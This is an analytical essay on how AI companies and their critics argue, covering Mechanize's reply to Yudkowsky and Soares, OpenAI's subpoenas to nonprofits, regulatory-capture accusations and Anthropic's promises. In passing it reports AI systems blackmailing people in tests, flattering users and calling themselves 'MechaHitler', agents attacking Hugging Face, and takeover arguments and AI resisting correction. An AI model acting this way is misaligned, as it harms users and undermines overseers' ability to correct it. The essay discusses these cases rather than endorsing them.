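Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims eventually to automate all valuable work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they say they want to answer the people who think their work will destroy the world, but that there is "no standard argument to respond to". They choose Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the nearest thing to one. They complain that it relies on parables, and that the chapter with its main argument devotes over 1,400 words to an imaginary AI company and cites almost no experiments. They call its method closer to theology than to science, meaning that it builds untestable theories about beings that don't exist.

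Barnett and colleagues then answer the book anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI systems have "alien drives", and their online appendix lists examples such as Claude blackmailing people in tests, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT flattering its users. Barnett and colleagues reply that this behaviour is rare and that it is all too human, pointing out that Hitler was a real person.

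The book also compares training an AI to evolution, which gave humans tastes nobody could have predicted, such as a liking for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think the comparison fails because natural selection can act only on genes, while gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, adjusts all the network's connections directly. They think gradient descent is closer to the way a brain learns, and human learning is often predictable. For example, someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

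Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that humanity will get only one try, because nobody can correct an AI that is already strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems can sometimes resist control but can't take over. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. During that period developers could find and fix problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

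These are object-level objections, but they fit awkwardly with the charge in the essay's title. Barnett and colleagues say that the theory predicts that AI systems will plot to kill everyone, and that we rarely if ever catch one doing so. (They wrote this eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though that attack wasn't a plot to kill everyone.) They also say that the theory can accommodate every observation. These claims can't both be true of the same version of the theory, because the absence of such plots counts against it only if it predicts them in today's systems.

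Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar problem. They treat bad behaviour as support for their theory, but say that friendly behaviour reveals little. They can defend treating the two somewhat differently, since companies train models to sound friendly and don't train them to blackmail people. But if finding blackmail makes the theory more likely, then looking for blackmail and not finding it must make the theory at least slightly less likely.

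When a reader reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter replied that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until models are very capable. The commenter added that when researchers do produce it in a laboratory, sceptics call the experiment artificial. Another commenter disputed the reply about evolution, arguing that being able to adjust every connection doesn't give developers fine control over what a model learns. Developers make those adjustments with a simple scoring rule and a standard update procedure, which the commenter said would easily fit into DNA.

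A third commenter, who found the pessimists fairly convincing, thought the lack of a single text was no excuse, because people can read several and answer the best version of the argument. In this commenter's version, the AI's drives needn't be alien, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish wishes would be dangerous too. Someone objected that this was no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. That objection is a good defence of the essay as a review of their book but, as the objector accepted, refuting the book would not refute other arguments for the same danger.

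Much of the thread was about people's salaries and motives. The reader who first recommended the essay regretted that only one comment so far had addressed its substance.

### Why so many critics are rude

Safety critics can be rude themselves. In the same thread, a commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying that people who expect human-level AI to take more than 30 years are no smarter than "a potted plant". The commenter thought it was nearly impossible to argue with him calmly. But many people who worry about AI make the same complaint about their own critics.

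Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, funds a lot of AI safety work. A sceptic of AI doom, writing on the movement's forum, agreed that much outside criticism of the movement is hostile or lazy, and blamed this on who bothers to write. The sceptic imagined a man called Dave who has never thought about God. Two polite missionaries visit him with brochures and well-prepared arguments. No atheists visit, and when he looks for them online he finds bad memes and people complaining about their parents. Dave concludes that God is probably real. He has overlooked that most atheists see no need to convert anybody, so the ones he finds are mostly those with a grudge or a taste for mockery.

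Similarly, people who think AI may kill everyone have strong reasons to raise money, hire staff and prepare rebuttals, while most people who disagree don't respond. Suppose that 1,000 people read the case for AI doom and reject it. Of these, 960 publish nothing and 40 publish a reply, 30 of them because they are angry. Three-quarters of the published replies will then be angry, though only 3 per cent of those who disagreed wrote an angry one. The tone of the replies is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the case against AI doom. The sceptic added that the more motivated side can also be right. The people who warned that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer were more motivated than their opponents, and they were correct.

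One commenter doubted parts of this explanation, arguing that careful researchers would not have written hit pieces unless someone had paid them, and that people love to criticise. Another said that Gebru makes shallow, hostile remarks about groups she dislikes but also writes rigorous papers, and that people use the remarks to dismiss the papers without rebutting them.

The sceptic also noticed that the movement responded more to a hostile article than to a polite, peer-reviewed argument. Leif Wenar's hostile article in *Wired* magazine drew a lot of discussion and several replies. At about the same time, the philosopher David Thorstad was presenting his polite argument against one of the movement's central beliefs, and it got modest approval and a few comments. If the readers' real complaint was about tone, they should have given Thorstad more attention. The sceptic suggested that they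 pick the substantive points out of hostile articles, or pay people with no stake in the matter to examine the arguments.

Someone else on the forum did offer to pay AI ethicists who shared the outlook of Gebru's paper between $20 and $100 for object-level reasons why people shouldn't take the threat of extinction by AI seriously. Complaints about the culture of people who worry about extinction didn't count, nor did general remarks about how hard it is to predict the future. The arguments had to be the ethicists' own, but they didn't have to persuade anyone, and a link to something already published was enough. Gebru, Bender and two others could claim the full $100.

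The writer Émile Torres responded first and recommended their own book. Another reader then pointed out that Torres does think AI could cause human extinction, and the person offering the money corrected the post. We can't infer much from the others' silence. A hundred dollars is little for a researcher's time, they may not have seen the offer, and the person who made it admitted that the others might already have published such arguments.

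### A test for evasion

A company may sincerely object to how a critic argues, or it may use the objection to avoid the criticism. If the critic's way of arguing is its real reason for not answering, the company should also object when people who agree with it argue the same way, and it should be willing to answer once the critic corrects the problem.

Google's lateness figures don't show whether it applied its rule to friendly speakers. To find out, we would need to compare how often it stopped late papers that praised language models with how often it stopped late papers that criticised them. If Google had stopped 2 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second, lateness could hardly have been the reason. Some evidence suggests that content mattered. Simonite reports that after Gebru left, another researcher, Nicholas Carlini, complained that company lawyers had changed a paper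 on language models, playing down the problems it reported and removing references to Google's own technology. Engadget's *Google fires another AI researcher who reportedly challenged findings (updated)* describes a dispute over Google's claim that computers could design some chip components better than people. Google said that a paper in which its own staff challenged the claim "did not meet our standards", and that it had thoroughly vetted the original. Both statements may be true, but outsiders would have to see the two reviews to know whether the standards were the same.

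Altman's rule, as he stated it, covers only criticism, so a director who praised OpenAI in public wouldn't break it. Barnett and colleagues apply one of their rules unevenly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to dragons, which would be dangerous whether they grew up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison partly because dragons don't exist. But their own argument for gradual progress also relies on something that doesn't exist, generations of genetically enhanced humans who could defeat everyone else.

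They do much better on the other half of the test, because they answered the book without waiting for anyone to fix its faults. Google did badly, at least by Gebru's account, because it told her to withdraw the paper when she asked what to change. We can't tell in Altman's case, because nobody has published evidence of how he would have responded if Toner had made the same points privately.

A critic can't fix every fault a company objects to. If she published without warning the company, she can't go back and give notice, but the company can show that it answers other critics who give notice. The company could also keep finding new faults each time she fixed one, so it should say at the start what a critic must do to get an answer.

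A company that fails the test may still be right about the criticism itself. Dean could have used the deadline as a pretext and still have been right about the energy research, and the way to find out is to read that research.

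## How have AI companies and their critics used each other's funding and motives?

A company can investigate its critics' motives as well as comment on them. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents, to nonprofits that had criticised it. It asked who funded them and what they had said about the company. The groups questioned OpenAI's motives in turn, saying it was trying to frighten them.

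Claims about motives can be tested like other claims. If Elon Musk secretly pays a group to attack OpenAI, there should be payments, and the group will probably go easy on Musk's own companies. If an AI company warns of danger only to burden its rivals with regulation, the laws it supports should burden its rivals. People on both sides have made such accusations but have seldom said what evidence would disprove them.

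### The subpoenas

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Elon Musk, a co-founder, put in $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in 2024, accusing Sam Altman and his deputy of turning it into a moneymaking business without Musk's knowledge. Many nonprofits also opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company because they feared the original charity would lose control of the company and much of its own wealth.

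In April 2025 OpenAI filed counterclaims against Musk, complaining of "continued attacks" that included a "fake takeover bid" (OpenAI, 2025). In August a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to dismiss the claim that Musk had harassed OpenAI in a long campaign, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI’s Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*. OpenAI therefore had a legal reason to look for people Musk had paid to attack it.

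Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that at least seven nonprofits have said they received subpoenas. The nonprofits had very different connections with Musk.

| Group | What it had done | Connection with Musk or his lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Opposed the restructuring and worked on a California AI safety law, SB 53 | Filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments |
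| The Midas Project | Helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, a critical report, and organised an open letter | Filed no brief, and denies any contact with Musk |
| Ekō | Ran a campaign to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission | Filed no brief, and had campaigned against Musk |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Joined a campaign against the restructuring | Filed no brief |
| San Francisco Foundation | Asked California's attorney general to intervene | Says it had already told OpenAI that it had no relationship with Musk |
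| Future of Life Institute | Campaigns against large-scale risks from AI | Musk is an adviser and gave it $10 million in 2015 |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) | Opposed the restructuring | OpenAI suspected one because of the name of a company that owned a house |

Encode's brief was an *amicus*, or "friend of the court", brief, in which an outsider advises the judge without becoming a party to the case. Encode is also indirectly linked to Musk because, according to MEXC, it has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which he advises. That is not the same as taking money from Musk, but it is relevant to anyone investigating the connection.

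Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the nine requests OpenAI had made to Encode, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #15*. Five concerned Musk or others whom OpenAI suspected of working with him, such as Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. For example, OpenAI asked whether Musk had helped to found Encode or given it money. A sixth concerned bids to buy OpenAI.

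The other three demands applied whether or not Encode had anything to do with Musk. OpenAI wanted to know every source of Encode's funding, with amounts and dates. It also wanted every document Encode had about OpenAI's governance or about SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI made similar demands of other groups. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had to look for its documents on two other California bills, one of which might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring.

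### What OpenAI and the groups said

Kwon said Encode was one of the first outside groups to support Musk in court and had not fully disclosed its funding. He found it odd that a safety organisation would side with Musk, and said this raised "legitimate questions about what is going on". He wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI. He called subpoenas a routine part of litigation and said Encode could simply reply that it had no relevant documents.

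Most of the other groups had filed nothing in the case. Kwon said several organisations, some of them "suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns supporting Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was paying for them. He called the demand for "all" documents about SB 53 standard opening language that lawyers on each side expect to narrow through negotiation.

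Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, suspected more broadly that the groups' backers might own stakes in OpenAI's competitors. Al-Sibai, in *A Strange Conspiracy Theory Is Reportedly Spreading Inside OpenAI*, reports that the possible backers included Musk and Zuckerberg, along with Dustin Moskovitz and Pierre Omidyar, who had both invested in Anthropic. A group could truthfully say that it had never taken Musk's money without saying whether its other backers owned such stakes.

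Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that Musk didn't fund Encode, had never spoken to it and wasn't behind SB 53. If OpenAI had only written to Encode's office asking about its funders and any contact with Musk, he said, "maybe you could argue it was in good faith". But OpenAI also sent a sheriff's deputy to his home with a demand for his private messages to legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company's law firm had used its standard delivery service and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

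Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, also said he would happily have told OpenAI whether Musk funded him, and that his answer would have been "man I wish". He told Field that OpenAI could have looked up the group's tax filing, which showed it had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year. In practice, he said, OpenAI was asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public with whom he had discussed the restructuring.

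Johnston answered the remark about a "newly formed" group by saying that the Midas Project was 19 months old. Nineteen months before October 2025 was March 2024, around the time Musk first sued, so the group's age is weaker evidence of its independence than it seems. The date is also hardly evidence that Musk started the group, because many people were starting AI organisations then. Johnston's better reply was that his group had said Musk ran his own AI company, xAI, so badly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison". Someone secretly working for Musk would be less likely to say that.

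The groups also described how the subpoenas had harmed them. Johnston said every insurer he approached had refused to cover the Midas Project, and at least one explicitly cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said had saved it thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. But he admitted to the San Francisco Standard that if OpenAI had wanted to make the group's work harder, it had partly succeeded.

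### Dissent inside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the subpoenas on the day Calvin publicly described them. He agreed with his employer about Musk, who he said was "certainly out to get us". But he thought OpenAI had plenty of public material to fight Musk with, and many productive ways to take part in the debate over SB 53. He praised Calvin for speaking up but gave no opinion on the bill.

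Achiam argued that organisations come to misuse power through many small, borderline decisions that nobody challenges, and said he was challenging this one. He recalled the trouble OpenAI had got into over contracts that stopped former employees from criticising it, and said the company could lose people's trust if it even seemed to be attacking "the little guy". He called his colleagues humane and sincere, and did not accuse them of bad motives.

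Mowshowitz admired Achiam for publicly criticising his employer. He thought a company could reasonably expect employees not to do this without permission, so Achiam was taking a real risk. Some people on social media thought Achiam deserved no credit for doing what he was morally obliged to do.

Achiam had an interest in protecting OpenAI's reputation and knew the company from inside, so his testimony that the subpoenas worried someone senior there is quite valuable. It is less useful for deciding why OpenAI sent them, because he didn't claim to have seen the decision being made.

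### What the courts and later evidence showed

The court questioned how widely OpenAI was searching. In August 2025 a judge who had let OpenAI seek documents about Musk's takeover bid said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". Later that month a magistrate judge temporarily blocked further requests about the bid and any part Meta had played in it, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). The magistrate judge did not rule that the subpoenas to nonprofits were improper.

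Nothing further seems to have come of Encode's own refusal. Calvin told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that Encode had formally declined to hand over documents and that OpenAI hadn't replied. Kwon said that Calvin's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to respond to other requests, and that the period for gathering evidence had closed.

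OpenAI suspected a link between CANI and Musk because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. But the elderly owners said they had named the company after the street, which used to be called Tesla Street, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

OpenAI continued to look for people working with Musk. In April 2026 Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk, alleging that he had coordinated attacks on the company with Zuckerberg, according to Banker's *OpenAI призова главния прокурор на Калифорния да разследва Мъск* (2026). The same month OpenAI's lawyers asked the talent agency WME what work it had done for Musk and whether it was working with Meta or other competitors. This time they had a specific reason, because WME had started sending out press releases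 for Musk's lawyer, according to Jones's *OpenAI goes after Ari Emanuel’s WME in Musk legal drama* (2026).

In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Rogers accepted the finding. After the verdict, OpenAI published a page alleging that Musk and his intermediaries had led a smear campaign against it, and said there was evidence that he had coordinated with Zuckerberg. It didn't say there that Musk had funded any of the seven nonprofits. OpenAI might have evidence that it left out, although it would have had good reason to include it. Its suspicion that Musk was paying these critics remains unproven on the public record.

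### Was it legitimate to ask about funding?

Some of the questions were legitimate. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, argued that companies have no general right to know who funds their critics. But he accepted that OpenAI's counterclaims entitled it to information about Musk's alleged harassment, provided that it had good grounds for its requests and kept them narrow. A denial from the groups would not have settled the matter, since a group with secret funding would deny it too. (Page had worked with several of the groups on a letter against the restructuring, so he had his own side in the dispute. Readers can check most of his argument against the requests themselves.)

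Ray Seilie, a litigator, told NBC News he thought OpenAI was genuinely looking for links between Musk and Encode, even if its suspicion turned out to be wrong. He said a company trying to intimidate Calvin could have made him answer questions under oath for a whole day, but OpenAI asked only for documents.

However, Kwon had weak grounds for suspecting these particular groups. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, pointed out that most people in AI safety were sceptical of the restructuring, so it was not strange for a safety group to oppose it. A group's opposition was therefore very weak evidence that Musk funded it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that Musk funds 50 out of 1,000 safety groups and that all 50 oppose the restructuring, as do 70 per cent (665) of the other 950. The chance that an opposing group has Musk's money is then 50 ÷ 715, or 7 per cent, compared with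 5 per cent for any group picked at random.

The requests about SB 53 and OpenAI's governance are harder to defend. Kwon said lawyers usually start with broad requests and then narrow them, but a three-person nonprofit has to pay a lawyer to negotiate this or find one who will work for free. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that Kwon's approach might be appropriate between two giant companies but was "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees.

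*The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former employees. Readers had to take the Midas Project's word for those parts of the report, so its funding mattered there. But handing over everything would have exposed the sources to OpenAI, which they were criticising, and other employees might then have kept quiet.

We should test the groups' accusation of intimidation in the same way. If OpenAI mainly wanted to frighten them, we might expect it to choose its most active critics, whatever their connection with Musk, and to demand more than it needed, and it did both. But we might also expect it to pursue Encode when Encode refused, and by Calvin's account it did not. If OpenAI sincerely suspected Musk, we might expect it to ask informally first, but Johnston says it never asked him, and the San Francisco Foundation says it received a subpoena after volunteering the answer.

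The journalist Timothy Lee suggested a third explanation, that OpenAI might have hired lawyers who are aggressive with everyone and failed to supervise them, though he wasn't sure this was any better. Mowshowitz thought Kwon's response made this excuse less persuasive, because Kwon defended the requests instead of apologising for them. However, OpenAI's willingness to defend the requests afterwards doesn't show what anyone intended in August.

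### Could any answer have refuted the groups?

If OpenAI had discovered that Musk paid for all seven groups, it would have learned something important about Musk, and the groups that denied his funding would have been caught lying. People would then have had good reason to distrust any other claims from those groups that they couldn't check. Officials who had counted seven independent objections might also have decided they were hearing only one.

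But the objections to OpenAI's restructuring would have stood even if Musk had funded the critics. San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up* describes a petition that the foundation and more than 50 other organisations sent to California's attorney general, asking him to intervene. The foundation wanted independent governance for the charity's assets, which it said belonged to the public. It also questioned how much of the new company the charity would own and who would govern it. The answers depended on OpenAI's plans and charity law.

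Rogers and Delaware's attorney general also took the subject seriously, and nobody suggested that Musk was paying either of them. In March 2025 Rogers had refused Musk's request to block the restructuring but had offered to hold an early trial because of "the public interest at stake", Fortune reported. According to Page, the attorney general had filed a brief in the case.

Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, said her colleagues had asked OpenAI's representatives their questions months before the subpoena and got no answers. She worried that reporters would cover the subpoenas instead of "what's really at stake here". Calvin had a similar worry. He kept quiet until the governor had signed SB 53 so that a quarrel between Encode and OpenAI wouldn't distract people from the bill's merits.

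OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. The verdict against Musk in May 2026 doesn't show that the nonprofits were wrong about the restructuring, because the jury decided only that Musk had missed a deadline. OpenAI's page says the jury decided "after carefully weighing all the evidence over a number of weeks", but the jurors deliberated for two hours. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* notes that the case ended before jurors could consider whether OpenAI's founders had misused Musk's donations or broken promises to him.

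### Baptists, bootleggers and regulatory capture

OpenAI suspected that its competitors were behind the warnings about it, while other people suspect AI companies of issuing warnings for profit. The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of this second argument in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had noticed that laws stopping shops from selling alcohol on Sundays benefited both Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who wanted less competition.

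Andreessen divided people who call for AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and "bootleggers", who stand to gain financially. His bootleggers include chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and freely available models. He also counted some paid safety researchers as bootleggers, because their salaries depend on people being afraid. Andreessen had a financial interest too, since his firm invests in the start-ups that such regulation might hurt.

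He acknowledged that people's arguments deserve consideration on the merits, whatever their motives. He then argued that AI is mathematics and code, with no evolved desire to survive, and so won't decide to kill anyone. The strength of that argument doesn't depend on who is a bootlegger. The pessimists would answer that survival, like power, is useful for almost any goal.

The bootlegger theory predicts that large companies will support rules that protect them and resist rules that don't. OpenAI's record fits this only partly. In 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models, which could have protected established companies. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. On SB 53, Goldman reports that OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with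 a federal agency or joined certain international frameworks. That would have helped a company like OpenAI, which already had such arrangements, mainly by relieving it of regulation rather than by burdening others.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of a similar scheme in October 2025. He was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, about his fear of what AI might become. Sacks wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* means getting regulators to serve the industry they are supposed to control. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

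Clark called the attack perplexing and said that working with start-ups had influenced Anthropic's views on regulation. Dario Amodei said in a public statement that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would make no sense for the company to harm them. He added that SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

This exemption is good evidence against Sacks's version of the theory. If Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups with paperwork, SB 53 was a poor way to do it, because the heaviest duties fell on Anthropic and its largest rivals. Anthropic also endorsed the bill months after it was introduced and less than a week before the legislature passed it, so the company was probably not the main cause. The evidence doesn't rule out a weaker version of the theory. Anthropic already published much of what the law requires,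 so compliance probably cost it less than it cost some large competitors. It might also expect later laws to apply to smaller companies.

We could test the weaker version by looking at how Anthropic responds to laws that would cost it more than its rivals. If it supported several of them, that would count heavily against Sacks, and if it opposed them all, that would support him. We still wouldn't know whether Clark was right to be afraid, because a company can profit from a true warning, as makers of smoke alarms do.

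In 2026 the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport added another label, "doom trolling". A troll says things to provoke a reaction, so the label suggests that people who predict disaster want attention. It may also mean that they don't believe their predictions, which we can test by comparing their public warnings with their private ones. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman told Musk in an email later released through Musk's lawsuit that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost certainly no. Because he was writing privately and had no product to sell, the email is fair evidence that he took the danger seriously then, but it is weak evidence of his motives a decade later.

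### When critics distrust everything a company says

Some critics distrust everything AI companies say about safety because the companies make money from AI. The drug trials justify some of this distrust when a company tests its own product.

But a general distrust of companies can be as hard to disprove as OpenAI's suspicion of its critics. The distrustful critic says that a company is protecting sales when it reports that its model is safe, and advertising the model's power when it reports that the model blackmailed someone in an experiment. If the desire for profit would explain both reports equally well, neither is evidence of that desire. Critics who want to be taken seriously should say in advance what a profit-driven company would never publish.

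If a company published a report that lost it a large customer or gave a regulator grounds to delay a release, critics would find it difficult to explain the report as advertising. The report would show that profit doesn't decide everything the company says, though the company's other claims could still be false.

### Promises

Character is more relevant when a company makes a promise. If Amodei says that a test found no dangerous behaviour, someone else can repeat the test. But if he says that Anthropic will stop training a model that becomes too dangerous, whether that turns out to be true depends on what he and his colleagues decide later, probably under commercial pressure. Their past behaviour is some of the best evidence available about that decision, so bringing it up is relevant.

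At the trial in 2026, former OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley expressed concern about Altman's truthfulness, according to UNB. It is reasonable to consider their testimony when he promises that OpenAI will serve humanity, though it would be a bad reason to reject a mathematical proof he published. It also matters that both women were on the board that briefly removed him in 2023.

Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, argues in *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy* (2025) that Anthropic's staff shouldn't assume its leaders will behave well when it matters most. He says the company pushed forward the frontier of AI capabilities after Amodei had privately assured people in its early years that it wouldn't. He also accuses Anthropic of weakening its published safety commitments and of lobbying against regulation that people would expect it to support, given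 its public image. He mentions, too, the non-disparagement agreements that some departing employees signed.

Anthropic's defenders can answer several of these charges. A private assurance is easy to misremember, and in 2023 the company said publicly only that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities, which is vaguer than a promise never to lead. It also held back its first Claude model, the decision Toner's paper praised. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, California's earlier safety bill, and after legislators made some of them, Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. If other companies were going to advance anyway, keeping Anthropic's models behind theirs might have achieved little.

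The last of these answers may show that Anthropic made the best decision, but it also suggests that the company will drop an intention once its competitors make it hard to keep. People who rely on a safety promise need it to hold in exactly those conditions. Samin could fairly say that a good excuse for changing course last time makes another change more likely, even if nobody lied.

His case would be stronger if he also counted the promises Anthropic kept. Suppose that a reliable company keeps 90 per cent of the promises that are hard to keep, that an unreliable one keeps 40 per cent, and that a company is equally likely to be either. If we hear only that it broke one, the chance that it is reliable falls to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.6), or 14 per cent. If we learn that it made five and kept the other four, the chance rises to 81 per cent. The figures are invented, and they assume that the company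 decided on each promise separately and that each was hard to keep, since even a long record of keeping easy promises would tell us very little.

Samin's title also allows an answer that doesn't depend on character. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the company's board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. But Anthropic has said that a large enough majority of shareholders can change this arrangement without the trustees' consent. If shareholders couldn't remove the trustees' powers, the public would have less need to know whether Amodei keeps his word, because the trustees could hold him to it.

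The San Francisco Foundation similarly asked for independent oversight of the assets of OpenAI's charity. OpenAI's restructuring left the charity with assets worth about $130 billion, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) describes the charity as still tightly linked to the company. Three months after the restructuring, other nonprofits were still asking how independent the charity was.

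## Do AI companies owe their critics an answer?

In a 2024 exchange on the forum LessWrong, longtime member Ben Pace argued that anyone making billions from machines they think might kill everybody should publicly debate a serious critic at least once about why they are building them and whether it will turn out well. The critic could be a Nobel laureate in the field, or someone who had worked on the danger for a decade before most people noticed it. People who doubt a chief executive's promises can ask for more, such as trustees or regulators with the power to hold him to them.

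Pace's opponent in the exchange thought this was unfair. The companies had published safety plans, and forum members often praised Anthropic's research. If a critic says some technical problem makes safe AI impossible, a specialist who has solved the problem can say so, and a chief executive's endorsement would not make the solution any better.

Pace compared himself and his opponent to peasants whose king lets his guards beat people. "I would like the King to answer for himself," he wrote, but his opponent was instead offering him a man in the next pub who thought the king was doing well. The opponent imagined a different king, who wants to vaccinate everyone. A council of thinkers predicts that the vaccine will kill the whole population, and other thinkers refute them. In the opponent's view, the king would add nothing by coming down from his castle just to say he agrees with the second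 group.

Pace replied that this story assumes a good king and gives nobody a way to hold a bad one to account. The opponent then changed the story so that the king takes the vaccine too. Likewise, the opponent argued, executives who build a lethal AI will die along with their families. The opponent thought this would restrain them more than a debate, after which they could go straight back to work.

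Pace thought high stakes usually make people rationalise more. Nobody would adopt a medicine that killed every patient within a week, but a ruler who stood to gain from a deal with the country selling it might persuade himself it was safe if it killed people ten years later. An AI executive could do the same by talking mostly to people who think about today's AI, avoiding those who might make him consider quitting, and telling himself that others would build it anyway. Pace also mentioned politicians whose pandemic policies hurt their own families. His opponent answered that politicians seldom die of their policies, and doubted that so many employees could be deceiving themselves. They parted on good terms after more than 40 comments.

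Pace's opponent is right about technical criticisms. As Yudkowsky argued about authority, once you have the full argument, it matters little who supplied it. But if the chief executive has never said how much risk he is willing to impose on other people, or what test result would make him stop, a specialist on his staff can only guess.

Sharing the harm also restrains executives less than it seems to. Suppose an executive thinks the chance of catastrophe is 12 per cent if a rival builds the first superintelligent AI and 10 per cent if he does. By his own estimate, building it makes his family safer. The danger gives him a good reason to check both figures, but if Pace is right about rationalisation, he may not check them honestly. Pace gave examples of rationalisation but no measurements, and a critic who has staked her reputation on disaster has a motive to rationalise too. Pace's argument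 is a reason to have someone other than the executive's friends question him about his figures, though it doesn't show that the figures are wrong.

### Where executives face questions

In a late 2025 discussion of Mikhail Samin's post about Anthropic's trustworthiness, an OpenAI employee wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was untrustworthy, that their leaders had changed their views as they learned more, and that blog comments were the wrong place to argue about it. When someone asked where the right place was, the employee pointed to critical press coverage of OpenAI and to its leaders' appearances at public events, on panels and podcasts, and in question sessions on Reddit.

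The questioner then asked for an example of OpenAI's leaders facing "a sequence of questions" that seriously tested whether their reasons for opposing regulation made sense on safety grounds. The employee had already said that they might not respond to further comments.

Asking for a sequence of questions was sensible. An executive on a panel can say that his company tests every model thoroughly. It takes a second question to learn that the company sent each dangerous request only once, and a third to learn why it thought once was enough. A journalist writing a critical article can't get these answers if the company declines to comment. Sam Altman would be a natural person to question this way because he changed his mind about licensing powerful models. He could answer one question by saying that circumstances had changed, but a few more might establish which circumstances.

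An Anthropic employee in the same discussion said they were "so very tired of these threads" and claimed to have non-public information that pointed in very different directions from Samin's evidence. A reader complained that comments like this often gave outsiders nothing to evaluate. The reader didn't mind an employee asking people to defer to their judgment, but wanted them to say they were doing so.

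Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on OpenAI's alignment team, was more open about this in another discussion. He said that OpenAI's safety staff didn't feel powerless, but that he wouldn't argue the point there because he didn't expect outsiders to take the company's word for it. He hoped to persuade them with "deeds rather than words". That is a fair way to handle a claim that rests on testimony, but OpenAI can set out its reasons for opposing a law for anyone to check.

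### Replies that addressed the arguments

Company researchers have sometimes answered critics in detail. Pace's opponent cited *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, in which eight members of the Google DeepMind team responded to Yudkowsky's list of more than 40 reasons to expect advanced AI to destroy humanity. For each section of the list, they showed how many of them agreed and disagreed, and added comments.

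The team largely conceded that AI won't stop improving when it reaches human level, and that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong aims could easily take over. One member noted that the second claim depended heavily on the word "sufficiently". They also largely agreed that a system that chooses actions by their results will tend to resist correction. This is close to the argument Amodei criticised, but the team hoped to avoid building systems that reasoned that way without limit.

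They disagreed most with the idea that somebody must perform a "pivotal act", a drastic step by a small group that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AI. They were divided on whether the world could agree not to build one. One member thought cooperation between Western AI companies was feasible and might be enough, or at least buy time. They also listed the questions behind their disagreements, such as whether AI will improve smoothly and whether it will become useful for safety research before it becomes good at deception.

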